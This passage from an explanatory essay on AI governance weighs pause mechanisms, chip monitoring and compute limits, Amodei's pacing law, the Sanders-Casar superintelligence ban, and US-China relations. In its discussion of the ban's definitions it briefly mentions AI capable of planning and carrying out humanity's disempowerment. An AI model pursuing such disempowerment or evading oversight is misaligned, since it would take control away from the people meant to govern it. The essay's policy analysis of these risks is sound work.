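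The break-even formula supports this. Suppose building the means for a pause costs 0.1 and, as before, the pause itself costs 1 and prevents a fifth of a loss of 100. If people paused only when the danger proved real, building the means would have an expected net benefit of 19*p* − 0.1, so it would be worthwhile at any risk above about 0.5%. If the proof came in time in only half of those cases, the break-even risk would be about 1%, still far below the 5% for acting at once.

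Some of the signatories have reservations. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic. The main objection to the letter is that it doesn't commit anyone to using the tools, and companies have already weakened earlier promises to pause.

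Scher and colleagues describe in detail the tools governments could use. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them, so governments could find existing chips, track new ones and inspect how owners use them. Owners would have to keep any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

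These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took roughly four times the computing power they would allow. But better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with the same computing power, so the limits would gradually lose their effect unless governments also restricted research. Research is harder to police than chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues also warn that monitoring may become impractical as chips spread and supply chains loosen. The option of pausing later therefore becomes harder to build the longer governments wait.

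Amodei's November proposal for a law to pace AI development would let the government block training or deployment if a model passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. It would cover models that companies use only internally, which earlier rules mostly did not. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The law is appealing because companies could keep developing AI as long as their safety work kept up. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House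 may still resist.

The AI Futures Project and Christiano want the leading companies to stop or slow down sharply now. This is the only proposal that could begin within weeks, because only a few companies would need to act to start it. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. The last reason is the weakest, since his own company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His claim that a pause is infeasible is stronger, because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support, and a pause by American companies alone would probably last only until a Chinese company caught up.

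*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set rules, and a search for international agreements. In Common Dreams, Sanders compares pacing AI development to easing off the accelerator while heading for a cliff, when the driver should brake. The best argument for a ban is that it does not leave companies to judge how far they can safely go.

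Any ban still has to define which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Current models arguably meet that definition already. The bill's alternative definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much closer to the danger, but no test can reliably detect that ability before it is too late. A limit on computing power is easier to measure, but it also stops harmless models. A permanent ban would do the most harm if the danger turned out to be small or solvable, because people would lose the benefits for good. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 public statement for a prohibition that would avoid some of that harm, because it would last only until scientists broadly agree that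 superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

### China

Every response except outside evaluation eventually raises the question of what China will do. President Trump answered the September warnings by saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins." China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The newspaper had some grounds for this, because in the same essay Amodei asked for China's cooperation and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies. In November he called for an end to China's remote access to data centres abroad.

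After Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, the US and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* quotes Xi as saying that AI development must always be "under human control". But Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. An incident channel is useful on any timeline and requires little trust, but it doesn't slow AI development.

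Amodei argues that a large lead over China gives democracies "breathing room" to be careful, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Scher and colleagues put the lead at around six months, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so his plan needs either a much longer lead or China's help. The export controls that would lengthen the lead also make that help harder to get.
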